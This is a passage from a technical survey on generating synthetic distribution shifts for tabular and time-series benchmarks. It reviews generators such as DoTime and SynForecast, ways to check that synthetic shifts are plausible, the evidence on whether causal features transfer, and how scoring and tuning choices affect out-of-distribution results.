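Memory can also look like drift. With the smoothing above, successive root values have a correlation of at least 0.95, so a 200-row window estimates an average no more precisely than about five independent rows would. Two windows can then differ considerably even if no mechanism has changed. Barboza and colleagues turned off the autoregressive noise, smoothing and seasonality for this reason when they measured the effects of their drift types over 200-row windows. A designer who leaves them on needs a control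 stream with the same memory and no scheduled drift.

### A second causal model that changes the first

CaDrift's user decides what changes and when. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, instead let a second SCM make those decisions at random, because they needed millions of drifting tables to train a foundation model. In their first SCM, each value is a weighted sum of other values passed through a simple function h:

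v := h(Σ_j w_j(c) v_j, ε),

where c is the time period, such as a year. Generating one table takes five steps:

1. Draw a random SCM, and choose some of its variables as the features and one as the target.
2. Choose a few of its causal links to change over time. The other weights w_j stay constant.
3. Draw a second random SCM, which takes the period c as its input and returns the changes to the chosen weights.
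4. Generate rows for each period with that period's weights.
5. Train the foundation model to predict the later periods from the earlier ones.

The outputs of the second SCM share causes, so several weights can change together, much as a new hospital policy might change several relationships at once. The features, target and changing links are placed at random, so the tables contain different mixtures of covariate, label and concept shift.

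Helli and colleagues trained the model on about 31 million generated tables, then tested it on eight synthetic and ten real datasets with a fixed cut-off date, as in Wild-Time's Eval-Fix. They had chosen its settings using twelve other datasets. The competitors included boosted trees, the original TabPFN and the Wild-Time methods. Most ran in three versions: with the period as a feature, without it, and trained only on the last period. The table compares Drift-Resilient TabPFN with the best competitor on each OOD measure.

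| OOD measure | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.749 → 0.844 | 0.820 → 0.822 |
| Accuracy | 66.5% → 75.4% | 71.2% → 73.6% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.164 → 0.126 | 0.083 → 0.062 |

Helli and colleagues report that overall AUC rises from 0.786 to 0.832 across the 18 datasets, but this gain comes mainly from the eight synthetic ones. AUC rises by almost 0.1 on the synthetic datasets and by only 0.002 on the real ones, which is well within the margin of error.

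The real-data results are still better than the AUC alone suggests, because the model improved accuracy and calibration. AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, while accuracy and calibration also depend on how high its probabilities are. The model may have corrected for changes in how common the outcome was without getting much better at telling cases apart.

Helli and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between synthetic and real data. Their synthetic tests have stronger shifts, with the model's AUC falling from 0.987 in-distribution to 0.844 out of distribution, compared with 0.887 to 0.822 on the real data. Real shifts are also more complex and harder to extrapolate. In one synthetic dataset, groups of points move over time, and the model successfully extrapolates the movement from four training periods to three later ones, but a hospital's next policy change may not continue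 any trend in its records. A benchmark made only of smooth synthetic drift would therefore probably overstate the value of models that extrapolate.

This generator's code is public, so it can also supply test data. It produces shifts between periods, but the rows within a period are independent and have no delayed effects. The model handles only fairly small tables, and the researchers had to sample some real datasets.

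Later foundation models use simpler methods to put drift into their training data. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) rescales and shifts some features in the rows to be predicted, and adds temporal and seasonal drift to ordered tables. It can switch each kind of shift on or off separately, which would be useful in a benchmark for isolating the effect of each. TAFFY, by Li and colleagues, uses related environments, some of them made by reweighting rows only within each class, but the environments have no order in time.

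### Delayed effects and paired series

Thumm, Anthony and Chen (2026), in *DoTime*, generate several connected time series with delayed effects. The value of variable i at time t is

X_{i,t} := f_i(causes at time t, causes at times t − 1 to t − K) + ε_{i,t}.

One graph contains the instantaneous effects, and each delay has its own graph of effects. The instantaneous graph can't have cycles, but the delayed effects can form them. For example, crowding today can lead a hospital to turn patients away tomorrow, which reduces crowding. In the released data, the graphs usually have three to ten variables and up to three delays.

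About 15% of the SCMs in the general mixture switch between regimes, which are different settings of the same model. At each step, the series is highly likely to stay in its current regime. With a 99% chance of staying, for example, it would switch every 100 steps on average. A user can also fix a variable's value, add a constant to the output of its mechanism, or move its value along a ramp or a wave for a limited time.

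Each series comes in two versions, one with an intervention and one without. In the continuous-time data, both versions use the same random noise, so they are identical until the intervention starts, and every later difference is an effect of the intervention. In the other data, the version with the intervention has new noise, so it shows what could happen after such an intervention, but not how the intervention would have changed the original run.

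| Released suite | Pairs of series | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | About 10,800 | Eight causal structures, including one where the effect can't be identified |
| RegimeSwitch | About 10,000 | Changes of regime at three levels of difficulty |
| Continuous | About 10,000 | Interventions of varying length, with outcomes measured at several delays |
| Generic-100k | 100,000 | A broad mixture, intended for training |

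DoTime measures how well a model estimates the effects of interventions, not how robust it is to distribution shift. The model receives the undisturbed series and a description of the intervention, and has to predict the outcome. In a shift benchmark, the model receives no such description when a mechanism changes.

The published results are also mixed for DoTime's own purpose. Thumm and colleagues mainly score whether a model gets the direction of the effect right. On the Identifiability suite, a model trained on interventions was right 66% of the time, compared with 57% for an identical model trained only on undisturbed series. Predicting the average of the earlier values was right 67% of the time. On RegimeSwitch, every method that predicts a direction was right 49% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. The new noise in the second series probably contributes to this, since no method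 can predict it.

The generator is still a good basis for a shift benchmark. A designer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a variable to forecast, and train a forecaster on series from an unchanged SCM.
2. Continue each test series twice with the same noise, once with the SCM unchanged and once with one mechanism altered for good.
3. Forecast both continuations with the fixed model, moving the forecast origin forward each time. The difference in error is the effect of the change.
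4. Repeat this for several strengths of the change.
5. Train a second forecaster on altered series to find out how much of the added error was avoidable.

Sharing the noise between the continuations makes the test much more precise. If a model's errors on the two continuations have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a tenth of the variance it would have with independent noise, so the designer needs only a tenth as many pairs for the same precision. Thumm and colleagues plan to add shared noise to the other suites in a second release.

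The designer has to keep at least one regime out of the training series, because a switch to a regime that already occurs there is not a distribution shift for the model. The designer also has to record every switch date.

In the released data, 28.7% of the series in Generic-100k and 4.6% of those in Identifiability consist only of zeros, because the generator sets a series to zero if its values grow out of control. A forecaster would predict these series perfectly, so they have to be removed before such a test. The outside influences on the series also have no trends or seasonal patterns, so the data can't be used to test how well a model handles a seasonal cause such as influenza.

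In June 2026, *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* noted that related work by Thumm's group had not validated its generated data against real causal time series. *DoTime*, a month later, reports two tests of models trained only on synthetic series. In a small wind tunnel, the model's error was 661, compared with 1,265 for repeating the last value, although the model didn't follow the finer movements. On concentrations of the drug warfarin in patients' blood, its error was 3.49, compared with 3.51 for repeating the last value. These results are some evidence that the synthetic series resemble one real system, but they provide very little evidence about drift.

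### Control over a series without a causal graph

Some generators control features of a time series through equations but have no explicit causal graph. They are easier to use, and a graph may add little for a single series.

Hoyez, Mirbach and colleagues, in *Which Time Series Domain Shifts can Neural Networks Adapt to?*, use a state-space model, in which inputs change a hidden state x, and the inputs and the state together determine the outputs y:

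dx/dt = Ax + Bv
y = h(Cx + Dv).

The term v is the input delayed by τ, the system's reaction time. The matrices A to D describe the system, A can change over time, and h can make the response nonlinear. A "content shift" changes the signals, like driving the same car at a different speed, while a "style shift" changes the system, like replacing the car with a truck.

The researchers simulated a chemical reaction and tested whether classifiers could recognise which of three temperature ranges it took place in. They compared an ordinary network with four domain adaptation methods, testing each type of shift at about ten strengths. RAINCOAT, which uses the frequencies in the signals, performed best under most changes to the reaction and under a longer reaction time. AdvSKM, which also uses frequencies, performed best under added noise.

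Two results show why a parameter's value is a poor measure of a shift's strength. When Hoyez and colleagues increased the reaction time, accuracy first fell but rose again beyond 14 steps, because the inputs repeat and a long enough reaction time looks like a short one. Raising the parameter β makes the reaction depend less on temperature and more on the speed of the gas. The outputs then contain less information about the temperature, so the task would be harder even for a classifier trained on the target data. They don't report such a classifier, so it is unknown how much of the lost accuracy could be avoided.

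Haque, Goudar and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSynth*, start from real measurements. They fit three equations to pulse and heart recordings and use the fitted values to set the ranges for the generated signals. The simplest equation is

s(t) = (1 + εt) sin(2πft + φ) + at,

a wave of frequency f whose height changes at rate ε around a trend with slope a. The second equation lets the timing of the wave vary, and the third adds two such waves together. Forecasters see 5 seconds of a signal and predict the next 10.

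To create a shift, the researchers train models on one range of frequencies and test them on two lower and two higher ranges. For the simplest equation, the training range is 0.85 to 1.10 cycles per second and the highest test range is 1.35 to 1.60. This is close to pure covariate shift. The past of a clean wave largely determines its future, so the correct forecast for a given input hardly changes between ranges.

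Errors in frequency grew for all twelve models as the test moved away from the training range. The three linear models seemed more stable than the others, but their small shift gap was again a sign of poor performance. Haque and colleagues explain that these models had already failed on the original signals, where they predicted a simple oscillation or the average.

Fitting the equations to real signals doesn't make the shifted signals realistic. For the two more complex equations, the lowest test range is 0 to 0.34 cycles per second, which as a heart rate is at most about 20 beats per minute. Below 0.2 cycles per second, the 5-second input doesn't contain a full cycle, so some of the error comes from giving the model too little of the signal.

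*SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting company Nixtla, presents a library of 32 generators, from random walks to simulated energy use. It belongs with the generators that control a series without a causal model, although it can also make training data. One of the 32, called TCM, follows the developers of the forecasting model Chronos-2 and appears to draw on random causal graphs, but the library adds its changes to every generator's output in the same way. The paper also reviews an older package called TimeSynth, which is unrelated to Haque and colleagues' work.

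The library first generates a series and then adds unusual values, gaps, or changes in level, trend or variance. Each addition uses its own random numbers, so switching one on doesn't change the underlying series. Sprangers and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier generators and found none that guaranteed this by design.

They used the feature to test how well three methods forecast the last 18 months of 300 monthly series, each 144 values long, with and without a single jump in level. The jump was three times the typical standard deviation.

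- Repeating the values from a year earlier was affected only by jumps in the last year before the forecast or in the forecast period itself.
- AutoETS, a classical method that fits the whole history, lost a little accuracy from any jump at least six months before the forecast.
- NHITS, a neural network that sees only the last 18 months, was strongly affected by jumps within those months and hardly at all by earlier ones.

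The experiment is small, but it shows that pairing can isolate a single cause for each difference in error. The results also make sense given how much history each method uses. A designer still has to scale the changes to each series, because the default unusual value is a spike of ten units whether the series averages 5 or 5,000.

Adding a change after generation can make connected series inconsistent with each other. If a designer adds a jump to hospital A's admissions, the number of occupied beds stays the same, which is impossible in reality. In an SCM, the beds would fill up over the following days. The library therefore works well for testing single series, but tests of connected series need a causal model.

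*SynForecast* also shows how much a missing feature can matter. Models trained on its series did badly on real hourly data. The training series had almost no daily cycle, and adding daily and weekly cycles reduced the error by 43% to 63%. A benchmark without such cycles could also be misleading, because it would test models on hourly series unlike those they will forecast.

### What each generator can vary

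A designer can choose a generator that suits the application, and may have to add anything it lacks. The designer may also want to check whether the models under test trained on similar series, because Thumm and colleagues report that both TabPFN-3 and Chronos-2 learned partly from random causal models with a time dimension.

| Generator | Data | What it can vary | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
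| CaDrift | Tables in time order | Any mechanism, on four schedules; memory and seasons | Delayed effects between columns |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Small tables divided into periods | The strength of a few causal links over time | Dependence between successive rows |
| DoTime | Connected series | Instant and delayed effects, regimes, interventions | Seasonal outside influences; a ready-made test of robustness to shift |
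| State-space simulator | Inputs and outputs of one system | Signals, noise, reaction time, internal dynamics | Shifts that begin partway through a series |
| TimeSynth | Single periodic signals | Frequency and noise | Sudden breaks; links between series |
| SynForecast | Single or multiple series | The underlying process; breaks, unusual values and gaps | The spread of a change from one series to another |

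## Checking that synthetic shifts are plausible

A designer can make a generator produce almost any shift, so a model may score poorly on generated data only because the test was unrealistic. Four questions help decide how far to trust the score, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

| Question | Test | How often researchers run it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the unshifted table resemble the real one? | Compare columns, correlations and the relationship with the target | Usually, at least in part |
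| Is the causal structure right? | Test the independences that the graph implies, and check the arrows against a past intervention | Sometimes, but mostly without the direction of the arrows |
| Does the change resemble changes that occur? | Measure how much the same mechanism varies between real domains | Rarely |
| Do models rank as they do under real shifts? | Score the same models on both and compare the orders | Rarely |

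### Comparing the unshifted table with the real one

Comparing one column at a time is the weakest test. Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik point out in *How Well Does Your Tabular Generator Learn the Structure of Tabular Data?* (2025) that a generator can score well on this test by sampling every column independently, which destroys all the relationships between columns.

For a shift benchmark, the relationship that matters most is P(Y|X). *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (August 2026) measures changes in it with a quantity called CJSD, the conditional Jensen–Shannon discrepancy:

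1. Pool equal numbers of real and generated rows.
2. Train one classifier to tell them apart from the inputs alone.
3. Train another to tell them apart from the inputs and the target.
4. Subtract the second classifier's average log loss on held-out rows from the first's.

If P(Y|X) is the same in both tables, knowing the target doesn't help and the ideal difference is zero. The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. When the inputs have the same distribution and completely determine the label, changing the labels of 10% of rows gives a CJSD of 0.069.

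The paper's author built three generators for each of two public tables, Adult (incomes) and Covertype (forest types). All three took their inputs from real rows and differed only in how they produced the target.

| Generator | Target | CJSD |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Drawn from a model of P(Y\|X) | At most 0.0002 |
| Shuffled | Drawn for a different, random row | 0.041 to 0.074 |
| Subtle | Relationship reversed for a tenth of the inputs | 0.008 to 0.038 |

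Comparing single columns detected neither fault, and a general measure of the difference between the joint distributions barely changed. The author deliberately introduced the faults, so the audit shows that CJSD can find them but not how common they are in ordinary generators.

CJSD can also miss a fault when the generated inputs look so unlike real ones that the first classifier is almost always right. The second classifier can then hardly improve on the first, so CJSD will be near zero however the target has changed. A designer should therefore check the first classifier's accuracy before trusting a low CJSD. If the first classifier is too simple, CJSD can be above zero even though P(Y|X) has not changed. In one such constructed case it was 0.024, and a more flexible classifier removed the false alarm.

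### Testing the causal structure

A causal graph implies that some columns are independent once others are known. If frailty affects a blood marker only through an infection, frailty and the marker should be independent among patients with equally severe infections. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) uses such statements to test 13 generators. It also checks for dependences that must be present, because a generator that sampled every column independently would otherwise pass.

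This test needs a known graph, which only six of the benchmark's 29 datasets have. For the others, the researchers propose "global utility". They treat each column in turn as the target, train models on generated rows to predict it, and test them on real rows. If the models predict admission codes with 72% accuracy, and models trained on real rows reach 80%, that column scores 0.9. Global utility is the average of these scores over all columns.

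The table gives some results for the six datasets with known graphs. The researchers rescaled the scores between the best and worst results on each dataset, so a score of 0.30 does not mean that 30% of the statements held.

| Generator | Single columns | Predicting the target | Independences | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE, which interpolates between real rows | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
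| Bayesian network, which learns a graph | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| TabDDPM, a diffusion model | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| TabSyn, a diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

SMOTE does best on the usual measures but preserves little of the wider structure, while TabDDPM preserves more of that structure but does worse on the usual measures. A shift benchmark needs a generator that does well on both, because the designer alters the inputs' relationships with each other as well as with the target. The diffusion models reproduce the structure best but have no graph to intervene on, while the two generators that learn a graph do much worse.

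On the six datasets, global utility had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the independence score, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary measure of predicting one target. Global utility also tracked the independence score better than any other measure when the researchers added more complex datasets with known graphs, so it is a useful substitute when the graph is unknown. However, rankings of generators can change between studies. In the researchers' earlier version, which used seven datasets, TabDDPM scored 24 out of 100 for independences on the classification tables and TVAE, another neural generator, scored 64. In the later version, TabDDPM scored 0.69 and TVAE scored 0.40.

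Some checks named after TabStruct don't test independences. *Shaping the Prior* adapts TabStruct to a generator whose tables have no fixed set of columns. It compares the pooled values and the overall pattern of correlations with those of four real tables. The generator beats an older one on all four, by between 0.006 and 0.014 on a scale up to 1, but the comparison doesn't test causal structure.

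### What the data cannot reveal about the graph

Several graphs can imply exactly the same independences, and TabStruct deliberately treats them as equivalent. They can still disagree completely about the effect of a shift. In the earlier worked example, the predictor averages frailty and the blood marker, and an SCM in which infection causes frailty fits the table as well as the true one. Suppose that a designer now makes every patient two units frailer:

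- If frailty causes infection, the infection and the marker also rise by two units on average. The predictor rises with them, and its error stays at 0.5.
- If infection causes frailty, the infection and the marker stay the same. The predictor is now one unit too high for every patient, and its error triples to 1.5.

Tests on the unshifted table cannot show which of these answers is right, so a designer needs outside knowledge or a record of a past intervention. For example, if a hospital once began admitting frailer patients for reasons unrelated to infection, the designer can check whether infections became more severe.

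Unrecorded causes create a similar problem. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, sicker patients get more treatment, so an SCM that omits illness would predict that giving each patient one fewer treatment lowers the return rate by 4 points, when the rate would rise by 2. A designer can't recover an unrecorded cause from the table but can add an artificial one to the SCM, vary its strength and check whether the benchmark's conclusions still hold.

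### Traces of the causal order in simulated data

Simulated tables can also contain clues about causal order that real tables lack. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) reports that variance tends to increase downstream in simulated causal graphs, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own. The paper defines varsortability as the share of directed paths from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, counting ties as half. In the worked example, frailty has a variance of 1, infection 2 and the marker 3. All three paths go from lower to higher variance, so varsortability is 1.

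With typical settings, varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in simulated linear graphs and more than 0.71 in common nonlinear ones. A method can then recover much of the graph without causal reasoning, by sorting the columns by variance and regressing each on the earlier ones. This baseline matched the leading algorithms of the time. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled all columns to the same variance, those algorithms failed to recover the graph or even an equivalent one. In real data, variance depends on the choice of units, so switching a distance from metres to kilometres divides its variance by a million.

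Rescaling doesn't remove every clue to the order of the variables. In a chain of four variables in which each equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. These correlations increase along the chain, and rescaling doesn't change them.

This matters most when a shift benchmark uses randomly drawn SCMs to compare causal methods, because a method could appear robust by inferring the causal order from the variances. To guard against this, a designer can rescale the columns at random and include the sorting baseline. The problem is smaller for an SCM fitted to a real table, because it reproduces that table's variances.

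### Testing a model on its own training family

Tabular foundation models often learn from randomly generated SCMs, so a benchmark made the same way may resemble their training data. *Shaping the Prior* shows how closely. Its generator can add a hidden common cause to several columns and the target, and it can create shortcuts that fail. In the labelled rows, a shortcut column is

x = λy + noise,

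and in the rows to be predicted it is

x = sρλy + noise,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, weakens the link and s, either 1 or −1, can reverse it. This is almost the same change as the weakening blood marker in the worked example. A model that has trained on many such tables would have an advantage in that test, but the advantage may not extend to a change in how a hospital records diagnoses.

To test whether adding shifts to pretraining helps, the researchers also trained the same small model on 40,000 tables from each version of the generator. Hybrid SCMs combine several kinds of mechanism in one graph. The figures are average AUC on two collections of real tables.

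| Pretraining tables | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic SCMs | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Basic SCMs with shifts | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| Basic and hybrid SCMs | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Basic and hybrid SCMs with shifts | 0.819 | 0.806 |

The paper concludes that synthetic shifts contribute independently, but they improve scores only with the basic generator and lower them with the better one. Both collections are ordinary benchmarks, so it remains unknown whether this pretraining makes a model more robust to real shifts.

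Jiang and colleagues treat the success of such models on real tables as evidence that SCMs capture much of the structure of real data. This inference is reasonable for unshifted tables, but it doesn't show that random changes to an SCM resemble real changes. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, for instance, had a clear lead in AUC on synthetic drift but almost none on real data. A designer can check for this by comparing a foundation model's lead over boosted trees on synthetic and real tests. A much larger lead on the synthetic tests suggests that part of it comes from the model's familiarity with that kind of synthetic data. Adding a generator with different kinds of mechanism would make the comparison fairer.

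### Comparing the change with real changes

To judge whether a change is plausible, a designer can estimate the same mechanism separately in many real domains. Suppose that the strength of a link averages 1.0 across ten hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.15 (the numbers are invented). Some of this variation is estimation error. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.09, the true standard deviation is about

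√(0.15² − 0.09²) = 0.12.

A 35% weakening is then nearly three standard deviations from the average. A benchmark could still include it as a rare event, but not as a typical difference between hospitals. The designer should also check which links vary together, since a new admission policy may change several at once.

A stricter test is to hold out one real domain, simulate the change that reportedly happened there, and compare the predicted drop in accuracy with the actual one. Subbaswamy and colleagues did something close to this when they matched the rate of test orders at a second hospital. The size of the drop matters as well as its direction. In Wild-Tab, errors rose far less on the simulated ship data than on the real data.

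### Checking the ranking of models

Most people use a benchmark to choose a model, so a synthetic test can be useful even if it gets the size of the drop wrong, provided that it puts the models in the right order. Suppose that real shifts rank five models A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and synthetic shifts rank them A, C, B, E, D. Five models form ten pairs. The two rankings disagree about B and C and about D and E but agree on the other eight pairs, so Kendall's τ is

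(8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

With only five models, a rank correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 agree with the real ranking at least this well, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time. With ten models, the chance would be below 1%.

Two further comparisons help to interpret τ. The first is the agreement between different real shifts. If rankings from two sets of real hospitals have a τ of only 0.5, we shouldn't expect a synthetic test to do much better. The second is the agreement between the real shifts and ordinary in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Good models often do well everywhere, so an ID ranking might also reach 0.6, in which case the synthetic shifts add nothing.

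The available evidence is not encouraging. In WOODS, the time-series benchmark, VREx, invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training ranked in one order on a synthetic dataset and in the reverse order on the real datasets with source domains (τ = −1). However, these are only three of the nine methods, and the synthetic results used settings chosen on the test domain.

Rankings can also depend on how strong the designer makes the shift. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted a misleading correlation in the training data and reversed it in the test data. Specialised methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the planted correlation was extreme. In that setting, models trained the ordinary way relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance. The specialised methods still did poorly compared with ordinary training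 on data without the planted correlation. A designer who reported results only from the extreme setting would have recommended the specialised methods.

### Do causal features transfer better on real tables?

One remedy for distribution shift, based on simple SCMs, is to predict only from the target's causes, since the effects may change. In the worked example, frailty alone becomes the better predictor once the marker's link weakens by more than 62%. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this remedy on 16 real tasks, 14 of them from TableShift.

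The researchers sorted each task's features using published research and expert advice. For diabetes, the clear causes include sex, education and former smoking. "Arguably causal" features, such as obesity and diet, may affect diabetes but may also be affected by it. Effects of diabetes include high blood pressure and heart disease. The researchers then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of features.

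- Models with all features had the best accuracy both in and out of distribution on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error.
- The shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with the clear causes on seven tasks. Causes alone had the smaller gap only for hospital deaths, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.
- On all five tasks with known effects of the target, adding the effects to the causes improved OOD accuracy.
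- Special causal training methods did no better than ordinary models given the arguably causal features.

Some of the causal sets were so small that the failure of models limited to them is unsurprising. For hospital deaths, only 5 of 7,491 features were clear causes, and on seven tasks the models limited to clear causes did little more than predict the majority class. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test. On 15 tasks, models using them had shift gaps indistinguishable from those of models using all features, so the extra features usually raised accuracy without making the models more fragile.

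Nastl and Hardt also checked whether their result came from how they had sorted the features. They tried 500 random sets of features per task, and none significantly beat the full set except on the school exercises. On that task, every set that did better left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly. Automatic causal discovery with the PC algorithm did not help either. It found causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, and for unemployment it selected the number of weeks worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an effect.

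These results are consistent with the theory. It guarantees that the causal predictor has the best worst-case performance when the inputs can change without limit, the table contains every direct cause of the target, and the target's mechanism stays fixed. Real tables rarely meet all three conditions.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable. In the three tasks with the largest differences, they found that features such as place of birth and race (in the income task) had some of the largest concept shifts, while many non-causal features had almost none. Either some features were misclassified as causal or non-causal, or unrecorded causes affected the results. This explains the result well, but anyone choosing features for a real table faces the same difficulty.

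They also simulate a case in which the ranking flips:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features, and s is 1 in training. At s = 1 in the test data, a model with all features wins, and at s = −1 the model with x alone wins. If x and r are independent and V is the variance of b·r, the errors are 1 + (1 − s)²V with all features and 1 + s²V with x alone. They are equal at s = 0.5, so dropping r helps only if its link loses more than half its strength. The simulation thus establishes that the answer depends on the size of the shift, but not that real shifts are this large. Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, yet in an SCM with this equation r would be a cause of y, and changing s would alter the target's own mechanism.

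The explanation by Reddy and colleagues, that hidden common causes make extra columns useful, has since gained some detail. In *When Shifts Happen*, the slides for a 2026 conference, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues give average OOD accuracy for five methods. These are three of them:

| Method | Clear causes | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
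| Plain neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the arguably causal features. Adding the rest makes little difference and slightly lowers the accuracy of two of the methods, so these results are stronger evidence against using a very narrow set of features than for using every column.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask when causal knowledge helps someone who has a few labelled rows from the target. Suppose that this person has k candidate sets of features, any of which might have a stable relationship with the target variable, and plenty of training data. In linear regression, n labelled target rows are enough to exploit the best candidate if its error is lower than the others' by at least about

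log(k)/n.

If the difference is much smaller, no method can do so reliably. Kostin and colleagues also prove that large changes in mechanisms produce large differences between candidates, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. In the worked example, the errors of the full predictor and the frailty-only predictor differ by 0.5 when the marker stops working and by about 0.12 when its link is halved. The second case therefore requires roughly four times as many labelled patients to tell which predictor is better.

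### Choosing between synthetic and real tests

The designer of a synthetic test controls what changes, and can therefore calculate how well the best possible predictor would do. Hospital A can also simulate a thousand epidemics, though its records may contain only one. But all the simulations share the designer's assumptions about how an epidemic works, so running more of them will not correct a wrong arrow in the causal graph.

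Real data include changes that nobody thought to simulate, such as a new definition of a diagnosis or an unannounced change in what a column means. Using real data also doesn't require justifying a causal graph. However, real data contain few large shifts, and the causes of those shifts are uncertain.

Real tests should carry more weight than synthetic ones in choosing a model, unless the synthetic tests have passed a ranking check. Synthetic tests are better suited to finding out why a model fails and preparing for events missing from the records. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed. They suggest two tasks where earlier research gives some hope: predicting pneumonia deaths among patients outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system.

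## Scoring models and reading the results

### Which score answers which question

A small shift gap (ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy) can simply reflect poor ID accuracy, as it did for some of the specialised methods in TableShift. For example, a model with 90% ID and 80% OOD accuracy has a larger gap than one with 82% and 79%, but is more accurate on both. A buyer can use the gap to see how much the developer's own figures overstate performance elsewhere.

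| Score | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| OOD score | How well does the model do in domains like those held out? | A hard domain lowers it for every model |
| Shift gap | How much worse is the model there than on familiar data? | Poor ID performance can make it small |
| Worst-domain score | How badly could a single hospital fare? | Small domains get low scores by chance |
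| Calibration error | Can a doctor take a predicted risk of 20% literally? | A model that gives everyone the average risk scores perfectly |
| Average rank | Which model usually beats the others? | It ignores the size of wins and losses |

The worst-domain score needs particular care when domains are small, because sampling noise lowers it. If a model's true accuracy is 80% at each of ten hospitals and the tester has 200 patients from each, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 75.6%, more than 4 points below the true accuracy.

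To measure calibration error, a tester sorts predictions into bins, such as 10% to 20%, and compares the average predicted risk in each bin with the share of its patients who returned. If a model predicts an average risk of 14% at a hospital where 22% of patients return, its calibration error is at least 8 percentage points, even if it ranks the patients perfectly. A hospital needs only the ranking, which AUC measures, if it phones its hundred riskiest patients, but it also needs calibrated probabilities if it phones everyone with a predicted risk above 20%.

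A proper scoring rule, such as log loss, rewards both calibration and discrimination. Its expected value is best when the model reports the true probabilities, so if patients' risks differ, a model that gives everyone the average risk scores worse than one that reports each patient's true risk. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such rules for numerical targets too, because TabPFN and TabICL predict a whole distribution while most benchmarks score only a single predicted value.

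Average rank can conflict with average accuracy. A model that beats another by 0.1 points on nine tasks and loses to it by 20 points on the tenth has the better average rank, but its average accuracy is 1.9 points lower. Relative regret measures how much of a loss was avoidable, which none of these scores show.

### Which data may choose the settings

A score also depends on how the tester chose the model's settings.

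| Data used for tuning | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen rows from the training domains | Nothing extra | It favours settings that suit familiar data |
| A held-out training domain | Several training domains and more computing | The shift between training domains may not resemble the shift to the target |
| A few labelled target rows | Someone to collect the labels | The score is inflated if the same rows also serve as the test |

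Results under different rules aren't comparable, because a method has access to information under the third rule that it doesn't have under the other two. In WOODS, for example, invariant risk minimisation did well on a synthetic dataset only when the researchers chose its settings on the test domain. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensors, mainly uses the first rule and warns that choosing on the test domain leaks information and makes results optimistic.

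Choosing a model's settings and testing it on the same rows can inflate its score, even when all the settings are equally good. Suppose a hundred settings all have a true accuracy of 78% at a new hospital, and a tester tries each on the same 500 patients and reports the best score. If the errors were independent across settings, that score would average almost 83%. In practice, models with different settings make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. Using separate rows for tuning and testing removes it, but a small tuning set makes the choice of settings less reliable. With 50 patients, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points.

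There is only weak evidence for validating on held-out training domains instead of random rows, although doing so seems closer to real use. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) developed a selection rule on two image benchmarks, then tested it unchanged on 14 target domains from two others. The rule shortlists 16 of 64 settings by ordinary validation, then picks the one with the best and steadiest accuracy on held-out training domains. Compared with ordinary validation alone, it raised class-averaged accuracy by 0.097 points (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960). It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with individual results ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. The rule may still have a small benefit, but that benefit would have to justify the extra training runs, which numbered up to nine per setting in this study.

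For large tables, the choice of validation data can matter much more. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on eight tables, with between 10,000 and about ten million rows. They chose settings using either rows from the training period or rows closer to the test conditions, usually from a later period. The choice made little difference on small training sets. But from about a million rows, networks tuned on training-period rows could keep improving in distribution while getting worse out of distribution, most clearly on weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM's results worsened less. One likely reason for the networks' decline is that tuning on training-period rows increasingly favoured larger networks, whereas about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best out-of-distribution results on most of the tables.

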